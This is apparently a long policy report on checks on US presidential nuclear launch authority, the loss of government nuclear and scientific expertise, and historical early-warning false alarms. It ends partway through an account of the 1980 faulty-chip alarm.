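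Cirincione, by contrast, thinks in *Why Was Nagasaki the Last City Bombed?* that officers would obey even an insane president, and that missiles would launch less than five minutes after the call. Both accounts fit the published procedure, which lets officers ask questions but does not oblige the president to answer them. Nobody knows how officers would behave, because no president has tested them.

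Questioning an order protects better against a leader's sudden whim than against a bad decision in a war. Greg Weaver, a former Pentagon nuclear policy official, told Knight-Boyle that he was not very worried about a president going mad on an ordinary day, but that there was little protection against one who was erratic in wartime. In a war, officers already know why the president is calling, and the president can plausibly claim that vital interests are at stake.

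### The duty to refuse an unlawful order

The Uniform Code of Military Justice requires officers to obey lawful orders and disobey unlawful ones. Disobeying a lawful order can bring up to five years' confinement in peacetime and death in wartime. Military law presumes that an order is lawful, so an officer who refuses one risks punishment if the order was in fact lawful.

The main legal test for a nuclear strike comes from the law of armed conflict, which requires an attack to be militarily necessary, to distinguish military targets from civilians, and not to cause civilian harm out of proportion to its purpose. In Weaver's view, killing 7 million Russian civilians would be proportionate if it could be shown to save 170 million Americans. Officers would have to judge such a claim before the strike, probably with advice from military lawyers, while courts could examine it only afterwards.

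Few officers would know enough to judge whether a launch order is legal. Missile crews receive only a short message that does not include the president's reasons or say whether an attack is under way. Only the senior officers at the command center and the head of STRATCOM would be in a position to judge. If the president has chosen a prepared option, lawyers have already reviewed it, which probably makes refusal harder. The Congressional Research Service expects legal doubts to lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to a refusal. The law also requires officers to carry out a legal order even if it would be disastrous.

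### Dismissing those who refuse

A president can relieve a general of command or fire the defense secretary at any time, and a deputy then takes over. In the Los Angeles Times, Andreasen and Lake doubted that refusal could restrain a president willing to replace anyone standing in the way. When Nixon wanted to fire the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal in October 1973, the attorney general and his deputy both refused and left office, and the next official in line carried out the order the same evening. Each replacement takes time and alerts more people, so refusals can still delay an order.

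Dismissals made long before a crisis may matter more, because they determine who will be on the call. Trump removed General Charles Q. Brown as chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the president's principal military adviser, in February 2025. According to War on the Rocks, the administration has removed senior civilian and military leaders at an unprecedented pace, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth plans to cut the number of generals and admirals by 20 percent. There is no public evidence that any of these removals concerned nuclear orders, but officers who have seen colleagues dismissed have more reason to keep their doubts to themselves.

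### Removal under the 25th Amendment

Section 4 of the 25th Amendment, ratified in 1967, lets the vice president and a majority of the heads of the 15 executive departments take away a president's powers without his consent. They must declare in writing to the Speaker of the House and the president pro tempore of the Senate that the president is unable to do the job. The vice president then immediately becomes acting president.

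The president can respond with a written declaration that no inability exists. The vice president and the cabinet majority then have four days to object. If they do, Congress has 21 days to decide the matter, plus up to 48 hours to assemble if it is not in session, so the dispute can last about 27 days. The president regains power unless two-thirds of both houses vote against him. Most scholars think the vice president stays in charge in the meantime, though the wording on the first four days is ambiguous.

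The transfer of power could take less than an hour once the signatures are ready. Persuading at least eight department heads to sign takes longer. The president chose all of them and can dismiss them, and he keeps full authority to order a strike in the meantime. If he disputed the transfer, two people might each tell the military that they were in command.

No vice president has used Section 4 of the 25th Amendment. After Trump's supporters attacked the Capitol on 6 January 2021, the House asked Vice President Mike Pence to invoke it, and he declined. Section 4 requires a finding that the president is unable to do the job, so it is better suited to a president who is in a coma or clearly deluded than to one who is lucid and reckless. Impeachment covers misconduct, but the president keeps all powers until the Senate convicts.

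### Schlesinger's instructions in 1974

President Nixon remarked that he could pick up a telephone and 70 million people would be dead in 25 minutes, according to CISSM, a security studies center at the University of Maryland. In the last weeks of Nixon's presidency, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger reportedly told the Joint Chiefs that any emergency order from the president should go through him or Secretary of State Henry Kissinger first, a check that did not exist in law.

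Nixon resigned without giving such an order, so nobody knows whether Schlesinger's instruction would have worked. As a cabinet secretary, Schlesinger had no legal authority to block an order the president was entitled to give, and Knight-Boyle points out that officers had no obligation to follow the instruction. The president could also have reached the command center without going through the Joint Chiefs.

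The instruction might have prevented a catastrophe, but it had drawbacks even though nobody used it. An appointed official had privately changed who controlled the nuclear forces, and neither Congress nor the public could object because they did not know about it. If the Soviet Union had attacked that summer, trying to reach Schlesinger or Kissinger could have taken up much of the time available for a decision. A defense secretary with worse motives could use the same method to take control from a capable president.

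### Milley's conduct in January 2021

On 8 January 2021, two days after the attack on the Capitol, House Speaker Nancy Pelosi called General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, to ask whether Trump could launch nuclear weapons. In *General Milley's 8 January phone call with Speaker Pelosi*, Milley (2021) told Congress that he had explained the president's sole authority to order a launch and assured her that there was no chance of an illegal, unauthorized or accidental one. He then went over the launch procedures with the vice chairman, the watch officer from the command center and other staff, and told the acting defense secretary about Pelosi's call.

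Bob Woodward and Robert Costa gave a different account of the meeting in a book published that September. In a passage quoted by The Daily Wire, they wrote that Milley told officers "not to take orders from anyone" about a nuclear strike unless he was involved. Pentagon officials replied that he had only made sure everyone knew their roles. Milley wrote in his memo that the chairman is outside the chain of command but belongs to a "chain of communication", and that the procedures require a decision conference that includes him.

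The two accounts differ on whether the chairman reminded officers that he should be on the call or told them not to act without him. The reminder would enforce an existing procedure and may slow a president who wants to skip it, while the instruction would give the chairman a veto that no law provides. No public transcript shows which he did, and the procedures are secret.

Milley also called his Chinese counterpart that day and in October 2020 to reassure him that the United States was not planning an attack. He later testified that he had coordinated both calls with the defense secretaries of the time, according to PBS's *Gen. Milley explains his calls with China over concerns about President Trump*. His conduct was closer to normal procedure than Schlesinger's, because his civilian superiors knew about the calls and he claimed no new power.

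The episode still damaged trust in the military's neutrality. Pelosi told colleagues in a letter that she and Milley had discussed ways to stop an "unstable president" from ordering a strike (KEYT, *Pelosi's letter on speaking with the chairman of the Joint Chiefs*). House Oversight Committee Republicans (2021) questioned Milley's respect for the chain of command. Senator Tammy Duckworth, a Democrat and Iraq War veteran, told The Washington Times (2021) that it was appropriate to ask to be kept informed, but that she had real concerns. A later president could conclude from the episode that a chairman should above all be loyal, which would weaken the check that Milley's defenders valued.

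Rumours of such interventions now spread easily. In April 2026 a former CIA officer, Larry Johnson, claimed that Brown's successor, General Dan Caine, had stopped Trump from using the nuclear codes. International Business Times UK's *Who Controls the Nuclear Codes?* reported that the White House called the claim false and that Newsweek found no corroborating evidence.

### Requiring a vote of Congress

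Most proposed reforms would replace informal checks with written rules. The *Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act of 2025*, introduced as H.R. 669 in the House and S. 192 in the Senate, would ban spending on a first nuclear strike unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorized the strike. Congress last declared war in 1942, so the bill would have made any nuclear strike in the current Iran war illegal.

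The bill would mainly affect the officers who receive the order. They would only have to check whether Congress had voted, instead of judging whether millions of deaths were proportionate. A president could still claim that the law was unconstitutional and order the strike, particularly if the country was already at war. The bill also makes no exception for an enemy that is about to fire a nuclear weapon.

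The bill would do less about false alarms. It treats a strike as first use unless the defense secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs have confirmed to the president that there "has been" a nuclear strike on the United States or an ally. That wording leaves open whether missiles still in flight count. If they do not, the bill would also forbid launch on warning. If they do, the two officials could confirm an attack that is only a false alarm. The 2017 version was weaker still, because it left this determination to the president alone, as the Congressional Research Service's *Legislation Limiting the President's Power to Use Nuclear Weapons* explains.

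Both versions are still in committee. The Senate bill began with Ed Markey and six cosponsors, whereas 13 senators and 82 House members cosponsored the 2019 version. Congress recessed at the end of September 2026 until after the November midterms, and bills that have not passed will lapse when its term ends in January 2027. *Coalition Urges Congress to Stop Trump From Nuking Iran* (Kyrylenko, 2026) reported on 1 November that more than 200 organizations wanted Congress to prevent a nuclear attack on Iran. But the Senate had already failed to pass a procedural resolution challenging Trump's war powers there, according to War on the Rocks.

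### A second official's consent

H.R. 3564 would require the defense secretary to certify to congressional leaders that a first strike was valid and legal, according to *Nuclear First Strike Security Act of 2025*, a summary from Rep. Scott Peters's office. In 2017, Columbia University professors Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman proposed that the defense secretary certify that a launch order came from the president and that the attorney general certify that it was lawful. Both plans make exceptions for a nuclear attack on the United States.

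Requiring a second signature could stop an impulsive or plainly illegal first strike if the official was willing to refuse. It would not prevent a lawful but foolish strike or a launch in response to a false alarm. The president appoints both officials and can fire them, so the check would be weakest under a president who had filled the cabinet with loyalists. Knight-Boyle adds that an unelected official's veto over the commander in chief may be unconstitutional, and the official might be dead or unreachable in a crisis. H.R. 3564 has not become law, and Peters's office lists only two cosponsors.

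### Consulting congressional leaders

Andreasen and Lake want a law requiring the president to consult congressional leaders before using nuclear weapons first, except in cases such as a declared war or a truly imminent nuclear attack. The leaders would have no veto, which makes the requirement easier to defend under the Constitution. Consultation would force a pause and involve people whom the president cannot fire. However, the president could still give the order over their objections, and there would be no time to consult them before retaliating.

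U.S. Congress' *H.R. 8902* (2022), introduced by then-Representative Elissa Slotkin, would have required the defense secretary only to notify Congress before carrying out a nuclear order without a declaration of war. A similar text at the House Rules Committee listed the Speaker, the other party leaders and the defense committees as the recipients of the notice, and applied only "to the extent practicable". Those notified could have protested but not stopped the strike. H.R. 8902 lapsed in January 2023.

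### No first use

Under a no-first-use policy, the United States would promise never to use nuclear weapons before an opponent did. H.R. 2603 and S. 1219 would make this policy law, but neither has been enacted. The promise could make an enemy less afraid of a surprise attack, and so less tempted to fire first in a crisis. If U.S. planners took it seriously, they might also stop preparing first-strike options.

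A president's promise not to use nuclear weapons first would not bind later presidents, and the president who made it could break it on impulse. A statute would be harder to reverse, but someone would still have to enforce it if the president ordered a first strike. Neither would prevent retaliation after a false alarm, because the president would believe that the other side had fired first.

Allied governments without nuclear weapons are a major obstacle to narrowing the role of US nuclear weapons. Dumbacher, in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?*, notes that they want the United States to keep the option of nuclear use against an enemy that inflicts extreme damage by non-nuclear means. The Obama and Biden administrations both considered narrowing the role of nuclear weapons but kept the option of first use. Policy is now moving away from a narrower role. Klippenstein (2026), in *Trump's Finger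 Gets Closer to Nuclear Button*, reports that Elbridge Colby, a senior Pentagon official, told the Senate that the department is increasing the president's nuclear options.

### Ending launch on warning

Former defense secretary William Perry and policy analyst Tom Collina want to take land-based missiles off alert and end the option of launching them on warning. Of the proposals, this one deals most directly with false alarms, because a president who cannot fire within minutes has to wait for better information. It would not stop a deliberate first strike with submarines or bombers.

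Weaver objects to taking missiles off alert on practical grounds. The Minuteman missile's guidance system is meant to run continuously, and it often fails to restart properly after maintenance. If both Russia and the United States took their missiles off alert, each might race to put them back on alert in a crisis, and whoever finished first would have a reason to strike. A less drastic idea, which Dumbacher calls "decide under attack", would let the president order retaliation immediately but have it carried out at a set later time. She thinks the military is unlikely to accept it.

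The Congressional Research Service's list of bills on launch authority contains none specifically about launch on warning. A president can already choose to wait out an attack and could change the launch-on-warning policy without Congress, but a successor could reverse that change.

### The case for sole authority

*Should Presidential Command Over Nuclear Launch Have Limitations?* (Whitlark, 2019) gives several reasons for leaving the decision with the president. Deterrence works only if an enemy believes the United States can use its weapons whenever the president orders it. An enemy who expected Congress to stall might take the chance to attack or make demands. One person can also decide faster and more secretly than 535 members of Congress. *The President and Nuclear Weapons* (Moniz and Nunn, 2019) traces the emphasis on speed to the Cold War fear of a sudden Soviet attack.

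The argument about allies applies even without a surprise attack. The United States has long let its allies believe that it might use nuclear weapons first if they were losing a conventional war. Whitlark doubts that any president could get a divided Congress to approve such a strike, even with unlimited time. If allied governments agreed with her, some might build their own nuclear weapons, giving more leaders the power to start a nuclear war.

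Sole authority also keeps the decision with an elected civilian, whom voters can remove, unlike a general or an attorney general who blocks an order. And everyone in the system knows whose order counts. If a law required the attorney general's approval, and the president called that law unconstitutional and ordered a strike without the approval, officers would have to settle a constitutional dispute during a nuclear crisis. Some might obey while others refused, and an enemy who noticed might attack before they resolved the dispute.

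Speed is the strongest argument for sole authority in retaliation, but *Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, published in the National Security Law Journal, finds that most reform proposals already leave retaliation to the president alone. For first use, speed matters in a few cases, such as when an enemy missile is being prepared for launch, but it is a poor reason to avoid consultation in a war that has already lasted for months. The concerns about allies and contested orders are harder to answer. However, the events of 1974 show that an order can be contested even under sole authority, because officials who distrust a president may invent their own rules. Knight-Boyle, a critic of the system, concludes that it may still be the best available as long as nuclear weapons exist.

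### Russia's shared codes

Russia may require more than one person to agree to a nuclear launch, since the president shares access to the nuclear codes with the defence minister and the chief of the general staff. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Whose Finger Is on the Button?*, the system is meant to prevent one person from ordering a launch alone, though it is unclear whether all three must agree. Some experts think first use involves additional people.

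If these accounts are right, a Russian president would find it harder than an American one to order a strike on impulse. A planned strike would be easier, because he chooses the other two officials and can replace them. Sharing the codes also gives those officials power over him, which became a danger when Yazov joined the August 1991 coup.

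## What is lost when scientific advice and nuclear expertise decline

Officials can question a nuclear order only if they understand the claims behind it. A defense secretary considering a first strike might hear that an enemy bomb is weeks from completion, or that American interceptors will stop the retaliation. Somebody in the government has to know whether such claims are true. That knowledge comes from specialists in government departments, weapons laboratories and universities, and a president can dismiss them or not consult them.

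### What "anti-science" means

Critics often describe this loss of knowledge as part of an "anti-science" trend. The term covers public distrust of scientists, leaders' rejection of expert findings, and the loss of specialist staff. Surveys measure distrust and payroll records show staff losses, but historians and journalists can document leaders' rejection of findings only case by case.

Public trust in scientists in the United States fell during the COVID-19 pandemic and has since partly recovered. Pew Research Center's *Do Americans Think the Country Is Losing or Gaining Ground in Science?* reports that 77 percent of adults have at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists, down from 87 percent in April 2020 but up from a low of 73 percent in 2023. Pew interviewed 5,111 people in October 2025 (*Trust in Science Survey*, 2026). Democrats (90 percent) are much more confident than Republicans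 (65 percent), and neither figure has changed much in the past year.

Between 2020 and 2023, Americans lost confidence in all eight groups that Pew asks about, not just scientists. Scientists still rank about level with the military and far above elected officials. *The surprising truth about trust in science* reports that throughout the period from 1973 to 2024, more than 80 percent of Americans had at least some confidence in the scientific community, although the share with "a great deal" dropped sharply in 2022.

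Trust in federal health agencies fell further, from about 75 percent in 2024 to between 60 and 62 percent in February 2026, according to Partnership to End Addiction (2026). But people in the same survey had more trust in the agencies' career scientists than in their leaders, as reported in Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Americans more confident in career scientists at U.S. health agencies than leaders* (2026). The decline therefore looks more like distrust of political appointees than of science.

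These survey questions were not about nuclear weapons, and public opinion affects nuclear decisions only indirectly. Voters who distrust scientists may not punish a leader for ignoring scientific advice, but a leader can also ignore scientists the public trusts.

Rejecting a finding is different from rejecting a recommendation. A president who builds a missile defence while accepting that it will let some warheads through has made a political choice, but one who insists that nothing will get through has rejected a finding. *Science Caught in a Rip Tide* (Finucane, 2025) gives an example of a rejected finding from weather forecasting. In 2019 Donald Trump presented an altered hurricane forecast to support his mistaken claim that the storm might hit Alabama, and his appointees then pressed government forecasters to agree with him.

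Governments can lose specialists through budget cuts, retirement or fear. Since 2022 Russian authorities have arrested three hypersonics researchers from one Novosibirsk institute on treason charges. Their colleagues warned in an open letter that the best young scientists were leaving the field.

### Science advisers from Eisenhower to Nixon

Dwight Eisenhower gave scientists a regular part in American nuclear decisions. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in October 1957, he appointed James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, as his science adviser and set up the President's Science Advisory Committee in the White House. Until then, much of his advice on nuclear testing had come through Lewis Strauss, who opposed a test ban and chaired the agency that made the weapons.

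In 1958 the committee advised Eisenhower that a nuclear test ban would serve American interests, and he proposed that experts from both sides study how to detect cheating. They met in Geneva that summer and concluded that about 170 land stations and ten ships could identify explosions down to about five kilotons, a third of the power of the Hiroshima bomb. Eisenhower used this result to open negotiations and suspended American tests in the autumn.

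The scientists had given Eisenhower a second opinion on a claim that suited the weapons builders, but their estimate soon proved too optimistic and also needed correcting. New data from American underground tests showed that many more earthquakes than expected would resemble small explosions. The physicist Albert Latter also calculated that exploding a bomb in a large enough cavern could make its seismic signal up to 300 times weaker. The two governments never agreed on how many on-site inspections to allow, and the treaty they signed in 1963 banned tests everywhere except underground.

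Later presidents found such advice less welcome. In January 1967, current and former science advisers told Lyndon Johnson that a missile defense would not work against a Soviet attack. That September, his defense secretary announced a smaller system, officially meant to defend against China. Many historians attribute the decision to pressure from Congress and the coming election.

Richard Nixon redesigned Johnson's system to protect missile silos and renamed it Safeguard. Several current and former members of the committee criticised it in public, and one of them, Richard Garwin, also testified against a supersonic airliner that Nixon wanted. In January 1973 Nixon abolished the committee and the White House science office. His administration called this streamlining, but many scientists saw it as punishment. The head of the National Science Foundation also became science adviser, with no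 role in military matters. Public confidence in science was high at the time.

Congress created a new White House science office in 1976. There is no clear case of a bad nuclear decision between 1973 and 1976 that the old committee would have prevented. Nixon had already signed a treaty limiting missile defences in 1972, and the army shut Safeguard down in 1976, within months of completing it.

### False confidence in missile defence

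A leader who overestimates a missile defence may take more risks, because the enemy's retaliation seems survivable. In October 2017, during a confrontation with North Korea, Trump said that American interceptors could knock out a missile 97 percent of the time. By then, the system that protects the United States from long-range missiles had hit its target in 10 of 18 tests, or 56 percent.

The higher figure probably came from assuming that the military would fire four interceptors at each missile. If each has a chance *p* of hitting, and their failures are independent, the chance that at least one hits is

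1 − (1 − *p*)⁴.

If each interceptor has a 56 percent chance of stopping a missile and failures are independent, four interceptors have about a 96 percent chance. But failures may not be independent, since one good decoy or design flaw could defeat all four. In the worst case, all four succeed or fail together, and the chance falls back to 56 percent. Even if the chance of stopping each missile were 97 percent, a salvo of ten, for example, would have about a one in four chance of getting at least one warhead through.

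Trump did not attack North Korea, so his false belief about the weapon did not lead to war. He made a similar claim in May 2025 about Golden Dome, a planned shield that would include interceptors in space, putting its success rate at close to 100 percent. In late 2026 the White House budget office asked Congress for $5 billion for Golden Dome, according to Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026).

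Confidence in a future defence can also hinder an agreement. At Reykjavik in 1986, Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev nearly agreed on enormous nuclear cuts, but Reagan would not confine research on his proposed missile shield to the laboratory. The next year, a panel of the American Physical Society concluded that at least a decade of research would be needed to find out whether the shield's laser and particle-beam weapons were feasible. Reagan's defenders reply that the programme helped persuade Soviet leaders to negotiate, and in 1987 the two governments signed a treaty eliminating intermediate-range missiles.

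### Checking treaties and tests

Governments need technical staff to tell whether another state is cheating, and mistakes are possible in both directions. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to test weapons above 150 kilotons. During the 1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of probably breaking this limit. The accusation depended on estimating an explosion's yield *Y*, in kilotons, from the magnitude *m* of its seismic waves:

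*m* = *a* + *b* log₁₀ *Y*.

The value of *a* depends on the rock below the test site. American analysts had worked it out largely from tests in Nevada, where hot rock weakens the waves. Waves from the Soviet site in Kazakhstan passed through colder rock and arrived stronger. Suppose that *b* is 0.75 and that an explosion in Kazakhstan gives a reading 0.3 units higher than the same explosion in Nevada. The Nevada formula then overstates the yield by a factor of 10 to the power 0.3/0.75, or about 2.5, so a legal test of 100 kilotons looks like an illegal one of 250.

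Seismologists inside and outside the US government spent years arguing that the Soviet Union was complying with the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited the size of underground nuclear tests. In 1988 each country measured an explosion at the other's test site, and the results supported the seismologists. Without them, the United States might have abandoned the treaty even though the Soviet Union was complying with it.

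Arms inspections also train people. In *The Quiet Erosion of Nuclear Expertise in an Age of Competing Crises*, Gross argues that treaties such as New START produced generations of inspectors, analysts and diplomats whose skills have no obvious peacetime substitute. New START no longer provides this training, and philanthropic funding for reducing nuclear risk is shrinking too. Gross puts it at only $40–50 million a year, and the MacArthur Foundation, which had provided about 30 percent of such funding, left the field in 2024.

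The US State Department has also cut back. In April 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced a plan to merge its arms control and nonproliferation bureaus under one assistant secretary instead of two. *State Reorganization to Merge Arms Control, Nonproliferation Offices* (Kimball, 2025) reports that current and former officials expected the merger to leave fewer senior people with less time for these subjects. Kimball runs the Arms Control Association, which campaigns for arms control treaties. He traces the decline through governments of both parties, starting with the Clinton administration, which folded an independent arms control agency into the State Department in 1999. The Bush and Obama administrations reorganised the bureaus again in 2005 and 2010.

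On 11 July 2025 the State Department began laying off 1,107 civil servants and 246 foreign service officers, according to Bloomberg's *State Department Starts Laying Off 1,300 Staff in Major Purge* (2025). The department has not published a clear count of how many worked on arms control. The diplomats' professional association told FedWeek that the cuts eliminated posts for nonproliferation experts. One of those laid off, who wrote in The Foreign Service Journal (2025), had advised on chemical and biological weapons and managed more than $50 million of nonproliferation programmes.

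Rubio defended the firings in PBS's *State Department is firing over 1300 employees under Trump administration plan* by saying that the department had reorganised deliberately to become more efficient and that closing a bureau removes the need for its posts. This argument is reasonable for duplicated administrative work but less convincing for technical specialists, whom the government may need again at short notice. In June 2026 Vice President JD Vance announced that Iran would readmit international inspectors, but Iranian officials denied this. Experts told Defense One (2026) that inspections could work again only with the help of US nuclear security professionals.

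### Looking after the warheads

Loss of expertise has already delayed American warhead work. In the 2000s the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency that maintains the warheads, needed to make more Fogbank, a classified material for submarine-launched weapons. Congressional auditors found in 2009 that the agency had kept few records from the original production in the 1980s and that almost all the staff who knew the process had left. Relearning it took years and tens of millions of dollars. Engineers eventually found that the new, cleaner process removed an impurity that the original material had needed to work.

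On 13 February 2025 NNSA dismissed a large group of staff during the Trump administration's cuts to the federal workforce. Officials told the Associated Press that up to 350 people had lost their jobs (CBS News, *Trump administration fires and then tries to rehire nuclear weapons workers*, 2025), while the Energy Department said fewer than 50 had. *NNSA Workers Fired, Rehired* (Flatoff, 2025) puts the number at about 300. NNSA (2025) told Senator Ed Markey in a letter that it had issued 177 dismissal notices and withdrawn 150 of them. Officials had worked from a list of about 300 staff on probation, which may explain the higher estimates.

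The reversal came within about a day, and the agency's acting head later said that everyone reinstated had returned to work (Salem, 2025, *Acting NNSA head says unfired employees have been contacted, returned to work*). Most of the 27 employees whose dismissals stood worked in administration, finance and communications. Two were engineers, one of them in the office that oversees Pantex, the Texas plant where contractors assemble and dismantle warheads.

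The dismissals were therefore less damaging than the first reports suggested, but NNSA was already short of staff. GAO (2024), the auditing office of Congress, found that NNSA's budget plans left it about 200 positions below its own estimate of its staffing needs. Press Enterprise's *Understaffed nuke agency hit by DOGE and safety worries* reports that in May 2022 NNSA had qualified people in only 21 percent of the posts for monitoring contractors' buildings at Los Alamos. By 20 February 2025, another 153 employees had asked to accept a government offer to resign. NNSA told Markey that the risks were "manageable" but that further reductions could have broader effects. It was running seven warhead modernisation programmes at once, up from one.

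During the government shutdown that October, NNSA sent home about 1,400 employees and kept 375, according to Defense Daily's *NNSA furloughs 80 Percent Of Workforce*. By April 2026 it planned to hire about 100 people to make up for earlier losses, as Exchange Monitor's *NNSA Williams* (2026) reported.

Contractors do most of the physical work on warheads, so cuts to federal staff mainly weaken supervision. There is no public evidence that the 2025 cuts caused a weapons accident. Renewed testing is a more likely source of nuclear danger. A government that loses confidence in its warheads may resume explosive tests, and others may follow.

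A careless statement can have a similar effect. On 30 October 2025, with most NNSA staff still at home, Trump announced that he had told the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons on an equal basis with other countries. NNSA, not the Pentagon, is responsible for nuclear explosive tests. On 2 November, the energy secretary said that the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions. On 5 November, Vladimir Putin ordered his officials to draw up proposals for possible Russian tests.

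### Questioning a claim before a war

Technical specialists are most useful when a government is about to act on a false claim. In 2002 the CIA told the White House that Iraq was buying aluminium tubes for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Centrifuge experts at the Energy Department thought the tubes were better suited to ordinary rockets. They were right, but the Bush administration used the CIA's version in its case for the 2003 invasion.

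In 2026, specialists may not have been close enough to the negotiations with Iran to object. On 26 February, two days before the war began, the president's envoy Steve Witkoff, a property developer, and the president's son-in-law, Jared Kushner, met Iran's foreign minister in Geneva. Witkoff later told reporters that Iran was using a research reactor in Tehran as cover for stockpiling uranium for weapons. Davenport (2026), in *U.S. Negotiators Were Ill-Prepared for Serious Nuclear Talks With Iran*, checked this claim against international inspectors' reports. The inspectors had publicly listed the reactor's fuel, which contained 45.5 kilograms of uranium enriched to 20 percent, enough to run the reactor for seven or eight years but too little for a bomb.

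The fuel was also in solid form. Iran would have had to turn it back into gas before enriching it further, and in June 2025 Israel had destroyed the plant used for that conversion. A much larger concern was Iran's separate stock of about 441 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, which was in gas form. Witkoff also wrongly said enrichment was taking place at the reactor and called Iran's main enrichment sites "industrial reactors".

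Davenport thinks such errors probably made Trump more impatient with the talks. But she also thinks he had probably already decided on war, in which case a better-informed envoy might have changed nothing. Witkoff made these statements after the attack, so they may have been justifications rather than what he told Trump beforehand. Some of Witkoff's suspicion was reasonable. The head of the international inspectors said that 20 percent "is a lot of enrichment", and Davenport herself does not think Iran's offer was strict enough.

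Former diplomats told Wang (2026) that Witkoff and Kushner lacked the expertise to reach an agreement. The Steady State's *The Art of No Deal*, an article by critics of the administration, reports that the White House said "a full suite of experts" was present for later talks in Pakistan or helping from Washington. It is not publicly known whether those experts could contradict the envoys.

### Political control of research grants

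Changes to research funding would take longer to have an effect. In May 2026 the White House budget office proposed rules requiring political appointees to approve all federal research grants. Peer review would be only advisory, according to Scientific American's *White House proposes new rules giving political appointees final approval* (2026). The proposal justifies the change as a correction to a "woke" agenda in grants under the Biden administration. In the Associated Press's *White House moves to give political appointees more power over federal grants* (2026), scientists said the change would put research funding in the hands of partisans without relevant expertise.

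The rules are not yet in force. Congress barred the budget office from finalising them through 11 December 2026, according to Legal 500's *Preparing For The Next Phase Of Uniform Guidance* (2026). But more than 100 organisations complained in November that other agencies, including the Energy Department, were trying to adopt parts of them, as Inside Higher Ed's *Coalition Warns Congress That Trump Is Changing Grant Rules* (2026) reported.

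The direct effect on nuclear weapons would probably be small, because the weapons laboratories work mainly under contracts. But universities use grants to train many of the physicists and seismologists whom the laboratories and monitoring agencies later hire. They also do research that a government may find unwelcome, such as studies of nuclear winter, the cooling that smoke from burning cities could cause. Appointees who judge proposals by presidential priorities could stop such work without disputing its findings. Elected governments are entitled to set broad priorities for public money, as supporters can point out, but this does not make an appointee a good judge of a seismology proposal.

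### When experts make things worse

More scientific influence does not always reduce nuclear danger. Scientists designed the weapons, and some campaigned for larger ones. In 1949 a committee of scientists led by Robert Oppenheimer advised against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Edward Teller and others lobbied for it, and Harry Truman sided with them. In the 1980s Teller promoted an X-ray laser for Reagan's missile shield, making claims that a senior colleague at his laboratory considered exaggerated. A president who wants to follow expert advice still has to choose between experts, some of whom work for institutions that benefit from new weapons.

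Experts can also be confidently wrong. American weapon designers expected the 1954 Castle Bravo test in the Pacific to yield about six megatons. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute almost nothing. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died. Some of the best nuclear physicists in the world were running the programme, so a shortage of expertise was not to blame.

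Hostility to science does not always extend to weapons work. Joseph Stalin let his officials destroy Soviet genetics while his physicists built an atomic bomb. The American cuts were also selective. NNSA exempted 503 posts from the resignation offer, including those of the agents who transport nuclear weapons, but the State Department closed posts in nonproliferation. A country that protects its weapons staff but dismisses the people who verify arms limits can keep a reliable arsenal while losing some of its ability to avoid using it.

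No known study measures how much the loss of expertise changes the probability of war. Nuclear-armed states have never fought a nuclear war with each other, and staff losses usually coincide with other changes, such as a new president or the end of a treaty. Researchers could more easily count intermediate failures, such as false accusations of cheating, delayed warhead repairs or wrong technical claims in briefings to leaders, but governments keep most of the relevant records secret.

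## False alarms and AI in early warning

The first technical claim to reach a president in a nuclear crisis may be that missiles are on their way. That claim comes from early warning, which consists of the satellites, radars and analysts that detect and assess a possible attack. It has been wrong several times. The moon, a test program, a failed computer chip and sunlight on clouds caused four of the best-known false alarms. Each time, people recognised the error because the warning did not fit something else they knew.

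### The moon over Greenland

On 5 October 1960, an American radar at Thule in Greenland reported missiles rising over the horizon. The radar had been in service for only a few days. Its computer rated the warning at the highest level, meaning 99.9 percent certainty.

The radar had detected the moon. Radar measures distance by timing how long a pulse takes to return, and an echo from the moon takes about two and a half seconds, far longer than the designers had planned for. The radar had sent more pulses in the meantime, so the computer matched the late echoes to the wrong pulses and calculated a distance of a few thousand kilometres.

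Officers at NORAD doubted the report because nothing else supported it. Nikita Khrushchev was in New York for a United Nations meeting and was unlikely to have ordered an attack on the country he was visiting. No warheads landed, and engineers later changed the system to reject echoes from so far away.

### A test attack on live screens

Early on 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed a mass Soviet attack, with more than 200 submarine missiles already in flight. American fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post, though the president was not aboard. A simulated attack written for tests had entered the live warning computer, Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained in a report to President Jimmy Carter. Odom, a member of the White House staff, forwarded Brown's report in *NORAD False Alarm* (1979).

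NORAD's staff could not immediately tell that the alarm was false. But the Pentagon command center and Strategic Air Command (SAC), which then ran the bombers and land-based missiles, also received some data directly from the sensors. Within a minute, officers there noticed that the satellites and radars were working normally and detecting nothing. Less than six minutes after the first alarm, a conference of senior officers concluded that there was no attack.

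Accounts differ on how the simulation got into the warning system. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* says a technician loaded a training tape by mistake. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* attributes the alarm to routine testing of an overworked computer. In *How Could a Failed Computer Chip Lead to Nuclear War?*, Wright (2016) finds it inexplicable that the computer sent the data on to the main warning centers. NORAD later moved its testing to a separate site, which cost $16 million according to GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981).

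Relations with Moscow were fairly calm at the time, which made officers more sceptical of the warning. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, still protested about the incident (UPI, 2019). Marshall Shulman, a senior State Department adviser, later said that such alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and that complacency about them disturbed him.

### A faulty chip

At about 2:26 a.m. in Washington on 3 June 1980, a display at Strategic Air Command (SAC) showed two missiles coming from submarines. Eighteen seconds later it showed more, and the count soon reached 200. SAC sent its bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines.

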